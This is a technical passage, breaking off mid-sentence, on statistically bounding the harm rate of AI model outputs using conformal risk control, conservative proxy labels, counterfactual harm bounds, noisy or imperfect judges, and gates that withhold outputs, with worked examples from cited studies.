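*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) uses a proxy that is proven to be conservative. The proxy is based on a robustness certificate, a test that an image passes only if no small change to it would flip a classifier's prediction. A stable image can still fail the test. Let H = 1 if some small change would flip the prediction, and J = 1 if the certificate fails. Then J ≥ H, apart from a small allowance for sampling error in the certificate. The certificate takes 1,950 runs of the model per image, so Zargarbashi and colleagues compute it only for a calibration set and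 use it to tune a score that takes one run. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the one-run score approved 56% of images and the full certificate approved 70%.

### Calibrating a gate on a conservative proxy

As before, let Lᵢ(t) be the 0/1 loss that output i would cause at threshold t. Let L̃ᵢ(t) be the same loss with Jᵢ in place of Hᵢ. Because J ≥ H, we have L̃ᵢ(t) ≥ Lᵢ(t) at every threshold. Conformal risk control on the proxy losses gives a threshold t̂ with E[L̃ₙ₊₁(t̂)] ≤ α. The inequality between the losses also holds for the new output at t̂, so E[Lₙ₊₁(t̂)] ≤ E[L̃ₙ₊₁(t̂)] ≤ α. Zargarbashi and colleagues use the same argument for adversarial inputs, where the larger loss is the worst that any permitted change to the input could cause.

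Another proof compares t̂ with the threshold that true labels would have given. Because the proxy losses are at least as large as the true losses, t̂ is at least as strict. The true-label threshold would have kept the expected harm to at most α, and a stricter gate never increases harm, so t̂ also meets the bound. This proof requires J ≥ H only on the calibration outputs and exchangeability only of the scores and true labels. The developer could therefore use a strict judge for some calibration outputs and a lenient one for others, as long as neither misses a harm.

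The 0/1 proxy loss also meets the usual conditions for conformal risk control, because it never rises as the gate tightens and is zero when the gate withholds everything. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) points to a separate reason the method is conservative, even with perfect labels. The rule assigns the new output the maximum loss at every threshold, although its possible loss under a strict gate may be much smaller.

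For a fixed model, the flag rate exceeds the harm rate whenever false alarms outnumber misses. Judge A misses 10% of harmful outputs, but it raises so many false alarms that its flag rate is still above θ. This can fail once a gate selects which outputs to release. Suppose the score V puts all of Judge A's false alarms below the threshold and all 200 of its missed harms above it. The gate then releases 200 harmful outputs in every 100,000, and none of the released outputs has a flag. If J ≥ H for every output, then every harmful output is flagged, so the flag rate among released outputs is at least their harm rate, whichever outputs the gate releases.

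The same reasoning covers the high-probability guarantee and the harmful share of released outputs, since replacing H with J can only raise either rate. It does not cover the share of harmful outputs that a gate releases, P(released | H = 1), because the label also determines the denominator of that rate. Judge C flags 5,920 outputs in every 100,000, of which 2,000 are harmful. A gate that releases 5% of the flagged outputs releases 296 of them. If all 296 are harmful, the gate has released 14.8% of the harmful outputs.

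### Harm that no experiment can show

A chatbot that tells a man his chest pain is indigestion harms him if he would have done better without that answer. Statisticians describe this with two potential outcomes for each person. Y(1) is the outcome if the person receives the treatment, here the chatbot's answer, and Y(0) is the outcome if not, with 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one. Harm, written H = 1, occurs exactly when Y(1) = 0 and Y(0) = 1.

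Each person either receives the treatment or does not, so nobody ever sees both outcomes. A randomized experiment measures μ1 = P(Y(1) = 1) from the treated group and μ0 = P(Y(0) = 1) from the controls, but not how often the two outcomes occur together. Suppose 90% of people do well with the treatment and 30% do well without it. Two very different worlds would produce these results:

| Per 100 people | Y(1) | Y(0) | World A | World B |
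|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped | 1 | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| Well either way | 1 | 1 | 30 | 20 |
| Badly off either way | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Harmed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

The treatment harms nobody in World A and one person in ten in World B. In both worlds, 90 people in 100 do well if treated and 30 do well if not, so an experiment of any size would look the same in either.

The experiment does limit the harm, however. Everyone whom the treatment would harm belongs to the group that would do badly with it, a share 1 − μ1, and also to the group that would do well without it, a share μ0. The overlap of two groups cannot be larger than either one, so

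θ ≤ min{1 − μ1, μ0},

where θ is the harm rate if everyone receives the treatment. In the example this is min{0.1, 0.3} = 0.1. World B reaches it, so no lower figure would be safe in every world that fits the data. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proved that the bound is sharp in this sense for each value x of a person's observed features. Averaging min{1 − μ1(x), μ0(x)} over the population gives the sharp bound on θ. The matching lower bound is the average of max{μ0(x) − μ1(x), 0}.

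Features can tighten the upper bound considerably. Kallus gives the example of an A/B test in which half of users click under both the old and the new version of a product. The change might affect nobody, or it might make half of all users stop clicking and the other half start. If past activity divides the users into two equal groups, one in which 90% click under either version and one in which 10% do, the bound is 10% in each group. The change therefore harms at most 10% of users instead of 50%. To identify the harm rate exactly, the features would have to predict the outcome perfectly under at least one of the two versions.

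Kallus applied the lower bound on harm to data on French jobseekers, where moving people from private to public job counselling slightly raised the average rate of re-employment within six months. With the jobseekers' features included, the lower bound and its lower confidence limit were both above zero, so some people would have found work with private counselling but not with public. His confidence intervals rely on large samples, though, so they give no finite-sample guarantee.

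### Conformal policy learning

In *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, Jin and Egami (2026) use a conservative proxy to decide whom to treat. They aim to keep the chance that a new person is treated and harmed by the treatment to at most α. In the simplest case, the data come from an experiment that gave each person a 50% chance of treatment.

Their proxy flags (J = 1) treated people who did badly and untreated people who did well. Anyone whom the treatment would harm has Y(1) = 0 and Y(0) = 1, so they do badly if treated and well if not, and are flagged either way. J ≥ H therefore follows from the definition of harm, although the flags alone can't be used to identify which people are the harmed ones. In World A, every flag is a false alarm. In World B, the flag is correct for every flagged treated person and for one in three flagged controls.

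The rule also needs a score V, computed from a person's features, that is higher when treatment looks safer. Let Gᵢ = 1 if person i is in the calibration set, which may leave some people out. For a new person, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of i with Gᵢ = 1, Jᵢ = 1 and Vᵢ ≥ Vₙ₊₁) / (1 + number of i with Gᵢ = 1),

and the rule treats the person if p ≤ α. With 500 people in the calibration set and α = 2%, it treats a new person if at most nine flagged people look at least as safe.

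The proof uses an "oracle" p-value, p*, which nobody could compute. As in the earlier rank argument, let W(x, h) equal V if h = 1 and −∞ if h = 0.

1. Define p* by ranking the new person's W(Xₙ₊₁, Hₙ₊₁) among the calibration values W(Xᵢ, Hᵢ), all with true labels. If the calibration people and the new person are exchangeable, the rank argument gives P(p* ≤ α) ≤ α.
2. Suppose treatment would harm the new person, so Hₙ₊₁ = 1. Both p-values then compare the calibration people with the same number, Vₙ₊₁. Since Jᵢ ≥ Hᵢ, everyone who counts towards p* also counts towards p, so p ≥ p*.
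3. A harmed person can therefore have p ≤ α only if p* ≤ α as well, so P(Hₙ₊₁ = 1 and p ≤ α) ≤ P(p* ≤ α) ≤ α.

If treatment would not harm the new person, p may be smaller than p*, but treating that person does no harm. As with other conformal p-values, the guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, so the harm rate of the rule from one particular experiment can exceed α.

Random assignment makes the people in the calibration set representative of everyone. Without it, a calibration set of only treated people can hide the harm. Suppose World B is the true one, and staff recognise the ten people in 100 whom the treatment would harm and leave them untreated. Every treated person then does well, so the calibration set contains no flags, and once it is large enough the rule treats everybody and harms 10% of them. Including both treated and untreated people in the calibration set avoids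 this, because those ten people do well without treatment and so receive flags. The proof for a calibration set with both groups does not use random assignment.

The new person must also be exchangeable with the people in the experiment, and the treatment must be the same. If the developer updates the chatbot after the experiment, Y(1) changes and the old flags may miss new harms. The comparison condition, which determines Y(0), matters just as much. An experiment that compares a chatbot with a bland conversation bounds harm relative to that conversation, which may differ from harm relative to a doctor's advice.

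Jin and Egami allow other forms of W, as long as changing a label from harmless to harmful never lowers W. Without this condition, a false alarm could remove a person in the calibration set from the count, and p could fall below p* for someone whom the treatment would harm.

The developer must also use people outside the calibration set to fit the models behind V and any rule for choosing that set. A flexible model fitted on the calibration people could memorise who did badly and give them all low safety scores. Almost any new person would then look safer than every flagged person in the calibration set and receive a tiny p-value.

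### Choosing the more informative group

The proxy is valid in both groups, but it raises more false alarms in one than in the other. If everyone has μ1 = 0.9 and μ0 = 0.3, the flag rate is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 among treated people and 0.3 among controls. With equal groups it is 0.2 overall. The worst-case harm rate is 0.1, so only the treated group gives a flag rate with no excess. In a large sample where the features say nothing more about who is at risk, the rule can treat a share of people equal to α divided by the flag rate:

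| Calibration set | Flag rate | Share treated with α = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Treated people only | 0.1 | 20% |
| Both groups | 0.2 | 10% |
| Controls only | 0.3 | 6.7% |

The better group can differ from person to person. For people who do well almost regardless of treatment, bad outcomes among the treated are rare, so the treated group is better. For people who do badly either way, good outcomes among the controls are rare, so the control group is better.

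Selective calibration makes the choice separately for each feature value x. Jin and Egami estimate μ1(x) and μ0(x) on separate training data. The calibration set keeps only treated people where the estimate of 1 − μ1(x) is no larger than the estimate of μ0(x), and only controls elsewhere. If the estimates are right, the flag rate at each x is min{1 − μ1(x), μ0(x)}, the sharp bound. If they are wrong, the rule may use a flag rate of 0.3 where 0.1 was available, but both rates are at least as high as the harm rate.

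Since each person had a 50% chance of either treatment, this keeps about half the people at every x and does not change the mix of features. At a 2% limit, the rule needs at least 49 people remaining in the calibration set before it can treat anyone, so the developer has to start with about 98. When the chance of treatment varies between people in a known way, Jin and Egami weight each person by one over the chance of being kept, and the finite-sample guarantee still holds.

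No method could do better than 20% in this example while guaranteeing the limit in every world that fits the data, because World B might be the true one. Jin and Egami prove a general version of this. As their estimates of μ1(x) and μ0(x) converge to the truth, the rule approaches the best performance possible under that guarantee, though the guarantee holds even if the estimates don't converge.

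The best choice of whom to treat depends on the score. To treat as many people as possible, the rule starts with those whose worst-case harm is lowest. To produce the most good outcomes, it starts with those who have the largest average benefit per unit of worst-case harm. Suppose one kind of person has μ1 = 0.9 and μ0 = 0.3, another has μ1 = 0.97 and μ0 = 0.94, and there are plenty of both. The worst-case harm is 0.1 for the first kind and 0.03 for the second. Under a 2% limit, treating only the first kind covers 20% of the population and adds 12 good outcomes per 100 people, while treating only the second kind covers 67% and adds two.

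Maximising the number treated can also produce perverse choices. In one simulation, this version of the rule gave many treatments to a group for whom treatment was slightly harmful on average, because both good and bad outcomes in that group were so predictable that the worst-case harm was small.

### Simulations and the conspiracy-belief study

Jin and Egami simulated experiments with 500 to 2,000 people, set α at 10% and averaged the results over 200 runs. They used a quarter of the people for calibration and the rest to fit the models. Across four settings, some with missing features or badly chosen models, both versions of their rule kept the average harm rate at or below the limit. Both versions also treated nearly as many people as a version that used the true μ1(x) and μ0(x).

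Three other methods went far over the limit. One maximised good outcomes without regard to harm, and another used its estimates of μ1(x) and μ0(x) without calibrating them. The third, by Li and colleagues (2023), assumes that people who would do well with treatment are, if anything, more likely to do well without it. Jin and Egami generated the outcomes so that this assumption was false and harm was always at its worst-case level. This is a hard test of their own guarantee, but it also ensures that Li and colleagues' method fails. Where the assumption is true, it allows the rule to treat many more people. With μ1 = 0.9 and μ0 = 0.3, it lowers the bound on harm from 0.1 to 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, so under a 2% limit the rule could treat 67% of people instead of 20%.

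They also applied the rule to an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in which people who had named a conspiracy theory they believed talked with a GPT model. The model tried to change the minds of the treated group and had a neutral conversation with the controls. Jin and Egami counted a belief score below 50 after the conversation as a good outcome. A person was therefore harmed if they scored 50 or above after the persuasive conversation but would have scored below 50 after the neutral one. They set α at 2.5% and tested the rule on 667 people.

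| Rule | People treated | Estimated worst-case harm (standard error) | Good outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 667 | 3.9% (1.1) | 27.4% |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0% | 10.0% |
| Treat 2.5% at random | 16 | 0.1% (0.02) | 10.4% |
| Conformal, most good outcomes | 605 | 2.5% (0.9) | 25.4% |
| Conformal, most people treated | 615 | 2.1% (0.9) | 25.0% |

The version aimed at good outcomes treated 91% of people and kept 89% of the improvement from treating everyone. Using features also lowered the bound on harm from treating everyone to 3.9%. Without them, it would have been 10%, the share of controls who ended below 50.

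The table is weaker evidence on safety. Jin and Egami say that treating everyone breaks the 2.5% limit, but 3.9% is an estimate of the most harm that could have occurred, and the actual figure could be below 2.5%. The standard errors, about one percentage point, are also too large to confirm that either conformal rule met the limit. The reason to trust these rules is the proof, but its premises may not hold here. The appendix lists "dialogue-length variables" among the features. If these describe the conversation that took place in the experiment, the treatment could have affected them, and nobody would know their values when deciding whom to treat.

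### Data without random assignment

Developers often have only records of who chose to use a model and how those people fared. Jin and Egami extend their method to such data by assuming that the recorded features explain every link between treatment and the potential outcomes. The data cannot confirm this assumption. They estimate each person's chance of treatment and use it to compute preliminary weights. They then adjust the weights until the calibration set matches the full sample on the average preliminary weight and the average estimated worst-case harm among people the rule would treat.

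The guarantee holds only as the sample size goes to infinity, if either the preliminary weights or the estimates of μ1(x) and μ0(x) converge to the truth. In simulations with a 5% limit on the harm rate, the rate stayed within the limit when one of the two models was right, but sometimes exceeded it moderately when both were wrong.

Keeping everyone in the calibration set avoids these estimates. By the proof above, that version has a finite-sample guarantee even if people chose the treatment for reasons that nobody recorded. It has more false alarms and so treats fewer people, but a developer who doubts that the recorded features capture those reasons may still prefer it.

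### Assuming monotonicity instead

*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) bounds counterfactual harm without trying out the system. The system gives an expert a short list of possible answers, such as diagnoses, and the expert must choose from it. It causes harm when an expert who would have been right alone is wrong with the list. The data cover only experts working alone, so the bound relies on an assumption about how they would choose with the list.

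The stronger assumption, counterfactual monotonicity, is that shortening a list never turns an expert's right answer into a wrong one, as long as the right answer stays on the list. Harm then occurs exactly when the expert answers correctly without a list and the list omits the right answer. The data record both conditions, so H is observable and ordinary conformal risk control can set the length of the lists. No experiment can check the assumption, because it concerns how the same expert would answer the same question under two different lists. It would fail if a doctor recognises a disease by ruling out a similar one and the list omits the similar one.

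The weaker assumption is that shortening the list in this way never lowers experts' average chance of being right. Experiments can test this assumption, but it gives only an upper bound on harm. The bound includes the cases above plus every case in which the expert is wrong alone and the list contains the right answer. This extra part grows as the lists get longer. A list of every possible answer changes nothing and so causes no harm, yet its bound equals the experts' whole error rate.

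Straitouri and colleagues tested the method under the stronger assumption, using people's attempts to identify objects in noisy images. Every system that shortened the list caused some harm, and the most accurate systems exceeded a 1% limit. Simulated experts working alone were right 77.1% of the time, and the best image classifier was right 84.6% of the time. The classifier must therefore have been right and the expert wrong in at least 7.5% of cases. Because the classifier's top answer is always on the list, the weaker assumption gives a bound of at least 7.5% at every list length, which is too high to certify a system built on that classifier at a 5% limit. Straitouri and colleagues also used a dataset of 194,407 answers from people who had the lists. Given answers from people working with and without a list, the bound min{1 − μ1(x), μ0(x)} holds without either assumption.

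## What a conservative proxy costs in power

A conservative proxy never understates harm, but its false alarms can stop a developer from certifying a safe model. Suppose a model has a harm rate of θ = 0.2% and the limit is α = 1%. Judge D flags every harmful output (s = 1) and 3% of harmless ones (f = 0.03), so it flags 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.002, or about 3.2%, of all outputs. This flag rate is about 16 times the harm rate and more than three times the limit.

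### Permanent loss and sampling loss

A bound U computed from Judge D's labels exceeds θ for two reasons. One is the gap between the flag rate and the harm rate, r − θ = f(1 − θ), which is 2.99 percentage points here at every sample size. The other is the margin for sampling error, U − r, which shrinks roughly as 1/√n. The table gives the exact 95% bound for a sample with the expected number of harmful or flagged outputs.

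| Outputs in the sample | Bound from trusted labels | Bound from Judge D's labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.63% | 4.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.29% | 3.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.22% | 3.3% |
| Unlimited | 0.20% | 3.2% |

When this model fails certification with trusted labels, the sample is usually too small. The model passes 55% of the time with 300 trusted labels and 95% with 1,000. With 1,000 labels from Judge D, it passes less than one time in a billion, and a larger sample makes a pass even less likely.

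More data can help only if r is below α, which requires f < (α − θ)/(1 − θ), or about 0.8% in this example. When f is just below that limit, the sampling loss is also larger, because the gap between r and α is small. With f = 0.5%, the flag rate is 0.7%, and the developer needs about 6,000 proxy labels for an 80% chance of certifying the model, compared with about 630 trusted labels. An automated judge can easily supply 6,000 labels, so the developer should check whether r is below α before considering n.

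### The minimum share a gate must withhold

A gate can meet a limit that the ungated model cannot, but it has to withhold some outputs. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* derives the smallest share. Let μ be the average loss before gating, with losses between 0 and 1, and let p be the share of outputs that the gate releases. If the average loss among released outputs is at most α, they contribute at most αp to μ. The withheld outputs contribute at most 1 − p, since no loss exceeds 1. So

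μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), which gives 1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

With true labels, μ is θ = 0.2%, which is already below the 1% limit, so the gate doesn't have to withhold anything. Calibrating on Judge D's labels replaces μ with r = 3.194%, and the gate must then withhold at least 2.2% of outputs. Out of 100,000 outputs, 3,194 are flagged, and the gate must withhold about 2,216 of these. That leaves 978 flagged outputs among the 97,784 released, or about 1%. If the limit instead applies to flagged releases as a share of all outputs, as in conformal risk control, the minimum share withheld is r − α, which is also about 2.2%.

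The gate reaches this minimum only if every output it withholds is flagged, so its score must predict the judge's flags rather than harm. Suppose a score ranks all 200 harmful outputs as the least safe but is unrelated to Judge D's false alarms. After the gate withholds those 200, 3% of the remaining outputs are flagged, and that share stays the same however strict the gate becomes. The gate would have to withhold everything to keep the flagged share of released outputs to 1%, even though its score identifies harm perfectly. If the 1% limit applied instead to flagged releases as a share of all outputs, the gate could release about a third of outputs.

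If Judge D can check every output before release, the gate can use its flags directly and withhold 3.2% of outputs. Losses are larger when the proxy label is impractical to compute for each output or comes too late. In the conspiracy-belief study, for example, the label depended on what people believed after the conversation.

Real scores often fall far short of the minimum. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* tested gates on tasks such as answering factual questions and extracting names from text, using six open-weight models and eight datasets. With error limits of up to 20%, its most powerful method certified a gate in only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and limit. On one name-extraction dataset, the largest model had an average error of 24%, so a 10% limit would require withholding at least 15.6% of its outputs even with a perfect score. The study's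 best general-purpose score was much less accurate, ranking a correct output above an incorrect one between 60% and 82% of the time, depending on the dataset.

### Random errors in the calibration labels

Careless labelling can have much the same effect as a judge that raises false alarms. Suppose each label is wrong with probability ε, whatever the output. The labels then behave like those of a judge with s = 1 − ε and f = ε, so the apparent harm rate is

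r = ε + (1 − 2ε)θ = θ + ε(1 − 2θ).

Such a judge misses some harm, so it is not conservative, but when harm is rare its false alarms far outnumber its misses. With θ = 0.2% and ε = 1%, the apparent rate is 1.2%. Reviewers who make one random mistake per hundred outputs would therefore prevent a model from meeting a 1% limit even though its true harm rate is a fifth of that limit.

The same formula applies to the outputs that a gate releases, if the errors are unrelated to the gate's score. Let x be the true harm rate among the released outputs. In a large sample, the gate passes only if x + ε(1 − 2x) ≤ α, so x can be at most (α − ε)/(1 − 2ε). When ε reaches the limit α, even a gate that releases only harmless outputs has an apparent harm rate of α.

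In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested how label errors affect a gate that decides which multiple-choice science questions a small model, Qwen3-4B, should answer. The gate was meant to keep the error rate among answered questions at or below 10%, with 95% confidence. They randomly split 1,172 questions in half 500 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other, and flipped some of the calibration labels. The second column below comes from the formula above, and the other columns come from their experiment.

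| Labels flipped | Highest error rate that passes in a large sample | Measured error rate | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 7.0% | 84.9% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 6.5% | 83.0% |
| 5% | 5.6% | 2.8% | 56.6% |
| 10% | 0% | 0.2% | 8.5% |

At 10% flips, the share of questions answered had a standard deviation of 17.4 percentage points, twice the mean. This suggests that the gate answered almost no questions in most splits and many in a few, where the flips happened to miss the questions with the best scores.

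This experiment seems to have tested a single global threshold, although Salem and colleagues present it as a test of their hierarchical method, which sets separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions. The results without flips are identical to those they report elsewhere for the global threshold, and the hierarchical method answered only 47.8% of questions on the same data.

Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026), in *IntroConformal*, ran a similar test on image descriptions by LLaVA-1.5, a model that takes images and text. They split each description into claims, and the gate deleted any claim that the model itself gave a low probability of being true. The loss for a description was the share of its remaining claims that were false, or zero if the gate had deleted them all. They calibrated on 400 images with some claim labels flipped at random, then measured the loss on 100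 other images with the original labels, averaging over 20 sets of flips.

| Claim labels flipped | Average loss | Descriptions with every claim deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.4% | 25.0% |
| 5% | 1.2% | 53.5% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 67.8% |
| 15% | below 0.1% | 77.1% |

The rule accepted a threshold only if the average calibration loss was at most 4.6%, which left a margin of 5.4 percentage points below the 10% limit. Correcting for the number of thresholds tried raises the guaranteed limit to 17%. With 15% of labels flipped, a description whose remaining claims are all true has an apparent loss of about 15%. An empty description counts as zero loss, so the average can stay within 4.6% only if at most about 31% of descriptions keep any claims. In the test, 23% did, and the gate met the limit by leaving the rest empty.

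### Is this graceful degradation?

Both papers say their method degrades gracefully. That is fair with 1% flips, where the science-question gate lost only 1.9 percentage points of its answers. With 10% flips, though, Salem and colleagues themselves call the system "nearly non-functional". Its low error rate at that point is weak evidence, because a gate that withholds every answer makes no errors, however bad its labels are.

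In another of their comparisons, most of the hierarchical method's apparent gain in safety also came from answering fewer questions. They set a single threshold so that it answered as many questions as the hierarchical method did. For Qwen3-4B, the error rate in the worst difficulty group then exceeded the limit in 1% of splits under either method.

Salem and colleagues argue that a system should fail loudly, by abstaining too often, rather than silently, by giving wrong answers. That is a good reason to prefer a gate that releases too little to one that releases too much. But the developer learns only that the gate releases very little, not why. A model with θ = 0.2% and 5% of its labels flipped has an apparent harm rate of 5.2%, the same as a model with accurate labels and a true harm rate of 5.2%. A developer who guesses wrongly could spend months retraining a safe model, or raise the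 limit for an unsafe one. Having a second reviewer relabel a few hundred outputs would help tell the two cases apart.

Withholding can also cause damage that H does not count, such as when someone with chest pain gets no answer. The result at 10% flips would be more accurately called "safe but unavailable". A developer who reports a gate's guarantee should also report its release rate.

The flips in both experiments were also random. Atabuzzaman and colleagues warn that systematic labelling errors could make the gate too permissive, which happens when the errors mostly hide harm.

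### A sharper proxy

The most direct remedy is a proxy with fewer false alarms that still catches every harm. Jin and Egami do this with selective calibration, which chooses between two groups that both have conservative flags.

A developer can combine two conservative judges in a similar way. If both flag every harmful output, the developer can ignore outputs that only one flags. Suppose both judges have f = 3%. If their false alarms are independent, the combined false-alarm rate is 0.09%, and the flag rate for the example model falls from 3.2% to 0.29%, well below the limit. If half of each judge's false alarms coincide with the other's, the combined false-alarm rate is 1.5%, which is still too high.

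The judges' misses can add up. If two judges each miss 5% of harmful outputs, and they miss different ones, the combination misses 10%. Making a single judge less sensitive carries a similar risk, since a cutoff that removes false alarms can also remove correct flags. In either case, the developer needs a new justification for the premise that J ≥ H.

### Subtracting the noise

False alarms sometimes come from random variation that the developer can estimate. *Denoised Conformal Alignment for Reliable Selection of Conditional Average Treatment Effect Predictions* (Lu, Chi and Zhang, 2026) considers a model that predicts a treatment's average effect on people with features X. The aim is to act only on predictions whose error is below a tolerance c. Let τ(X) be the true average effect, τ̂(X) the prediction and A = |τ̂(X) − τ(X)| the error, with H = 1 if A ≥ c. Nobody observes τ(X), so H is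 also unobserved.

From each person's treatment and outcome, Lu and colleagues compute a noisy estimate φ of the effect. If the models behind it are right, φ averages τ(X) among people with features X. Let V(X) be its variance among those people. Then

E[(τ̂(X) − φ)² | X] = A² + V(X).

A large squared difference may therefore mean a bad prediction or merely an unpredictable outcome. If the noise terms together vary 24 times as much as A² does, and independently of it, the correlation between the squared difference and A² is only 0.2. A gate built on that proxy mostly selects people with predictable outcomes. Lu and colleagues subtract a share ρ of the estimated variance V̂(X), and use

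Ă = √max{(τ̂(X) − φ)² − ρV̂(X), 0}.

They set J = 1 if Ă ≥ c. They then train a score to predict Ă from a person's features and select people using conformal p-values and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

The subtraction corrects the average but does not remove each person's noise. Suppose c = 1, the noise is normal with variance 4, and the developer knows that variance exactly. Full subtraction then lowers the chance of a false alarm from 63% to 28% for an accurate prediction with A = 0.5, but raises the chance of a miss from 30% to 61% for an inaccurate one with A = 1.5. The raw proxy already missed some inaccurate predictions, so it was not conservative, and the subtraction makes it less so.

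Lu and colleagues bound the damage from wrong labels. Let Δ be the share of calibration cases in which J differs from H. Each wrong label changes the count in a p-value by at most one, so no p-value moves by more than Δ. For a single candidate, the chance of selecting it when its prediction is inaccurate rises by at most the expected value of Δ. For a batch of m candidates, their bound on the expected share of inaccurate predictions among those selected is

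α + m·E[Δ].

The factor m makes this bound very weak for large batches. With 1,000 candidates, an average Δ of 0.1% adds 100 percentage points, so the bound is uninformative. Lu and colleagues give a rough condition for the extra term to vanish. The calibration set must be much larger than m² log m, which is about 7 million cases for 1,000 candidates.

Their main theorem states that the extra term disappears in large samples, but the proof assumes that Ă converges to A. Better estimates of V(X) do not make Ă converge to A, because the noise in each person's φ remains, as the example with a known variance shows. They also fit V̂(X) by regressing (τ̂(X) − φ)² on X. By their own equation, that regression estimates A² + V(X), so subtracting V̂(X) in full would remove the signal along with the noise.

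The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. In simulations where the noise varied between people, the method selected many more of the accurate predictions than three rival scores, and the share of inaccurate ones stayed close to or below the target. Lu and colleagues used ρ = 0.65 in those simulations, but only 0.15 when the outcomes had extreme values and some people had almost no chance of one of the treatments. Subtracting too much made the selections less reliable. They chose ρ on separate validation data, but those data contain φ and not A, so a developer without a simulator cannot check directly whether a given ρ is safe. Denoising may be a reasonable way to improve the score, because errors there only reduce power. If it is used to produce the calibration labels, the finite-sample guarantee no longer holds.

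### Trusting the judge only when it is confident

A developer can also keep an imperfect judge and use only its most confident verdicts. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, apply this to judges that pick the better of two answers. They accept a verdict only if the judge's confidence is above a threshold. They choose the threshold by fixed-sequence testing on about 500 human-labeled comparisons, using an exact binomial bound on the disagreement rate. With 90% confidence, the accepted verdicts then agree with the human majority at or above the target rate.

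As with a gate's score, a poor measure of confidence reduces only power. Jung and colleagues found that judges' confidence is higher than the rate at which people agree with them. They therefore ask the judge the same question several times, each time showing it a few examples of a different person's preferences, and average the resulting probabilities. For GPT-4, this halved the gap between stated confidence and agreement. When a cheap judge's confidence is too low, the comparison goes to a stronger one, and if the strongest judge's confidence is also too low, the comparison gets no verdict.

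On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, the target was 85% agreement. The method gave verdicts on 63.2% of comparisons and met the target in 91.0% of 1,000 random splits. A simpler rule used GPT-4 alone and chose the threshold at which agreement on the calibration data just reached 85%, with no margin for sampling error. It gave verdicts on 60.9% of comparisons but met the target in only 54.4% of splits. These judges date from 2023 and 2024, and better ones should give verdicts on more comparisons.

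Agreement is the wrong target for a rare harm, however. If 0.2% of outputs are harmful, a judge that calls everything harmless agrees with perfect reviewers 99.8% of the time. The developer needs a limit β on the harm rate among outputs that the judge confidently clears. Every other output has to count as harmful unless a person reviews it, which gives

θ ≤ P(not cleared) + β·P(cleared).

With β = 0.1% and a limit of 1%, the judge must clear at least 99.1% of outputs. If it gives no verdict on a third of them, as on Chatbot Arena, the bound is above 33%. Sending those cases to people avoids this but is expensive, and they are also harder to settle. In a test with a 90% target, the share of annotators who sided with the majority averaged 81.5% on comparisons without a verdict and 90.2% on the rest.

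Establishing β = 0.1% at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 cleared outputs with trusted labels, none of them harmful. A developer could use the same number of trusted labels on a random sample to bound θ directly, so the method saves labels only if the same β also holds for later models. Jung and colleagues tested a similar kind of transfer by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and testing on answers from others. Their method still met its agreement targets in more than 90% of splits. But the test measured agreement about which answer people prefer, so it does not show that a judge's miss rate for a rare harm would also carry over.

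## Proxies that miss some of the harm

Most judges miss some harm, so the premise J ≥ H fails for them. A judge's flag rate can still bound a fixed model's harm rate if the judge makes more false alarms than misses. A gate requires a stronger condition, because it tends to withhold the harmless outputs that the judge flags and release the harmful ones that the judge misses.

### When false alarms outnumber misses

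By the earlier formula for r − θ, a fixed model's flag rate is at least its harm rate exactly when misses are no more common than false alarms:

θ(1 − s) ≤ (1 − θ)f.

At θ = 2%, Judge A misses harm in 0.2% of all outputs and falsely flags 3.92%, so it passes. Judge B misses harm in 0.8% and falsely flags 0.1%, so it fails.

The condition depends on θ, which the developer is trying to bound, but the developer can check it using the flag rate. Let θ* = f/(f + 1 − s) be the harm rate at which the two kinds of error cancel, so that the flag rate also equals θ*. This is 29% for Judge A and 0.25% for Judge B. If s > f, the flag rate rises with θ, so a flag rate below θ* means that the harm rate is also below θ*, and the flag rate is then an upper bound on the harm rate. Since θ* rises with both s and f, the developer needs only a lower limit on each.

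However, this condition can hold for one population of outputs and fail for another. Suppose all of Judge A's false alarms are violent scenes in fiction and all of its misses are bad medical advice. Its flag rate overstates harm for the whole mix but understates it for medical advice alone. A gate also changes the mix by selecting which outputs to release.

### A gate that certifies itself

A gate that withholds whatever Judge A flags still releases 200 harmful outputs in every 100,000, as calculated earlier. If the developer also uses Judge A to label the 94,280 released outputs, the measured harm rate is zero. For a sample of 10,000 released outputs, the exact 95% upper bound is 0.03%, while the true harm rate is 200/94,280, or 0.21%, about seven times as high. A larger sample would push the bound further below the true rate.

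In general, the harm rate among the released outputs is θ(1 − s)/(1 − r), which for Judge B is 0.81%.

Few developers would openly use the same model to run a gate and to label the data used to certify it. Using a closely related model for the labels has a similar effect, because the two models miss many of the same harms.

The damage has a limit. A harmful output that passes the gate either has a flag or is one of the judge's misses. If the developer calibrates the gate on J at level α, then

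P(H = 1 and released) ≤ P(J = 1 and released) + P(H = 1 and J = 0) ≤ α + (1 − s)θ.

This bound holds for any score and requires only exchangeability. It gives the 10% worst case in the earlier example, where α was 2%, 20% of outputs were harmful, and the judge missed 40% of those. At θ = 2%, the extra term is 0.2 percentage points for Judge A and 0.8 for Judge B. To keep harmful releases to 1% of outputs, the developer would have to calibrate at α = 0.8% with Judge A and α = 0.2% with Judge B. But the developer can't compute the extra term from the judge's labels alone.

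The extra term disappears if false alarms outnumber misses at every threshold that the gate might use, so that

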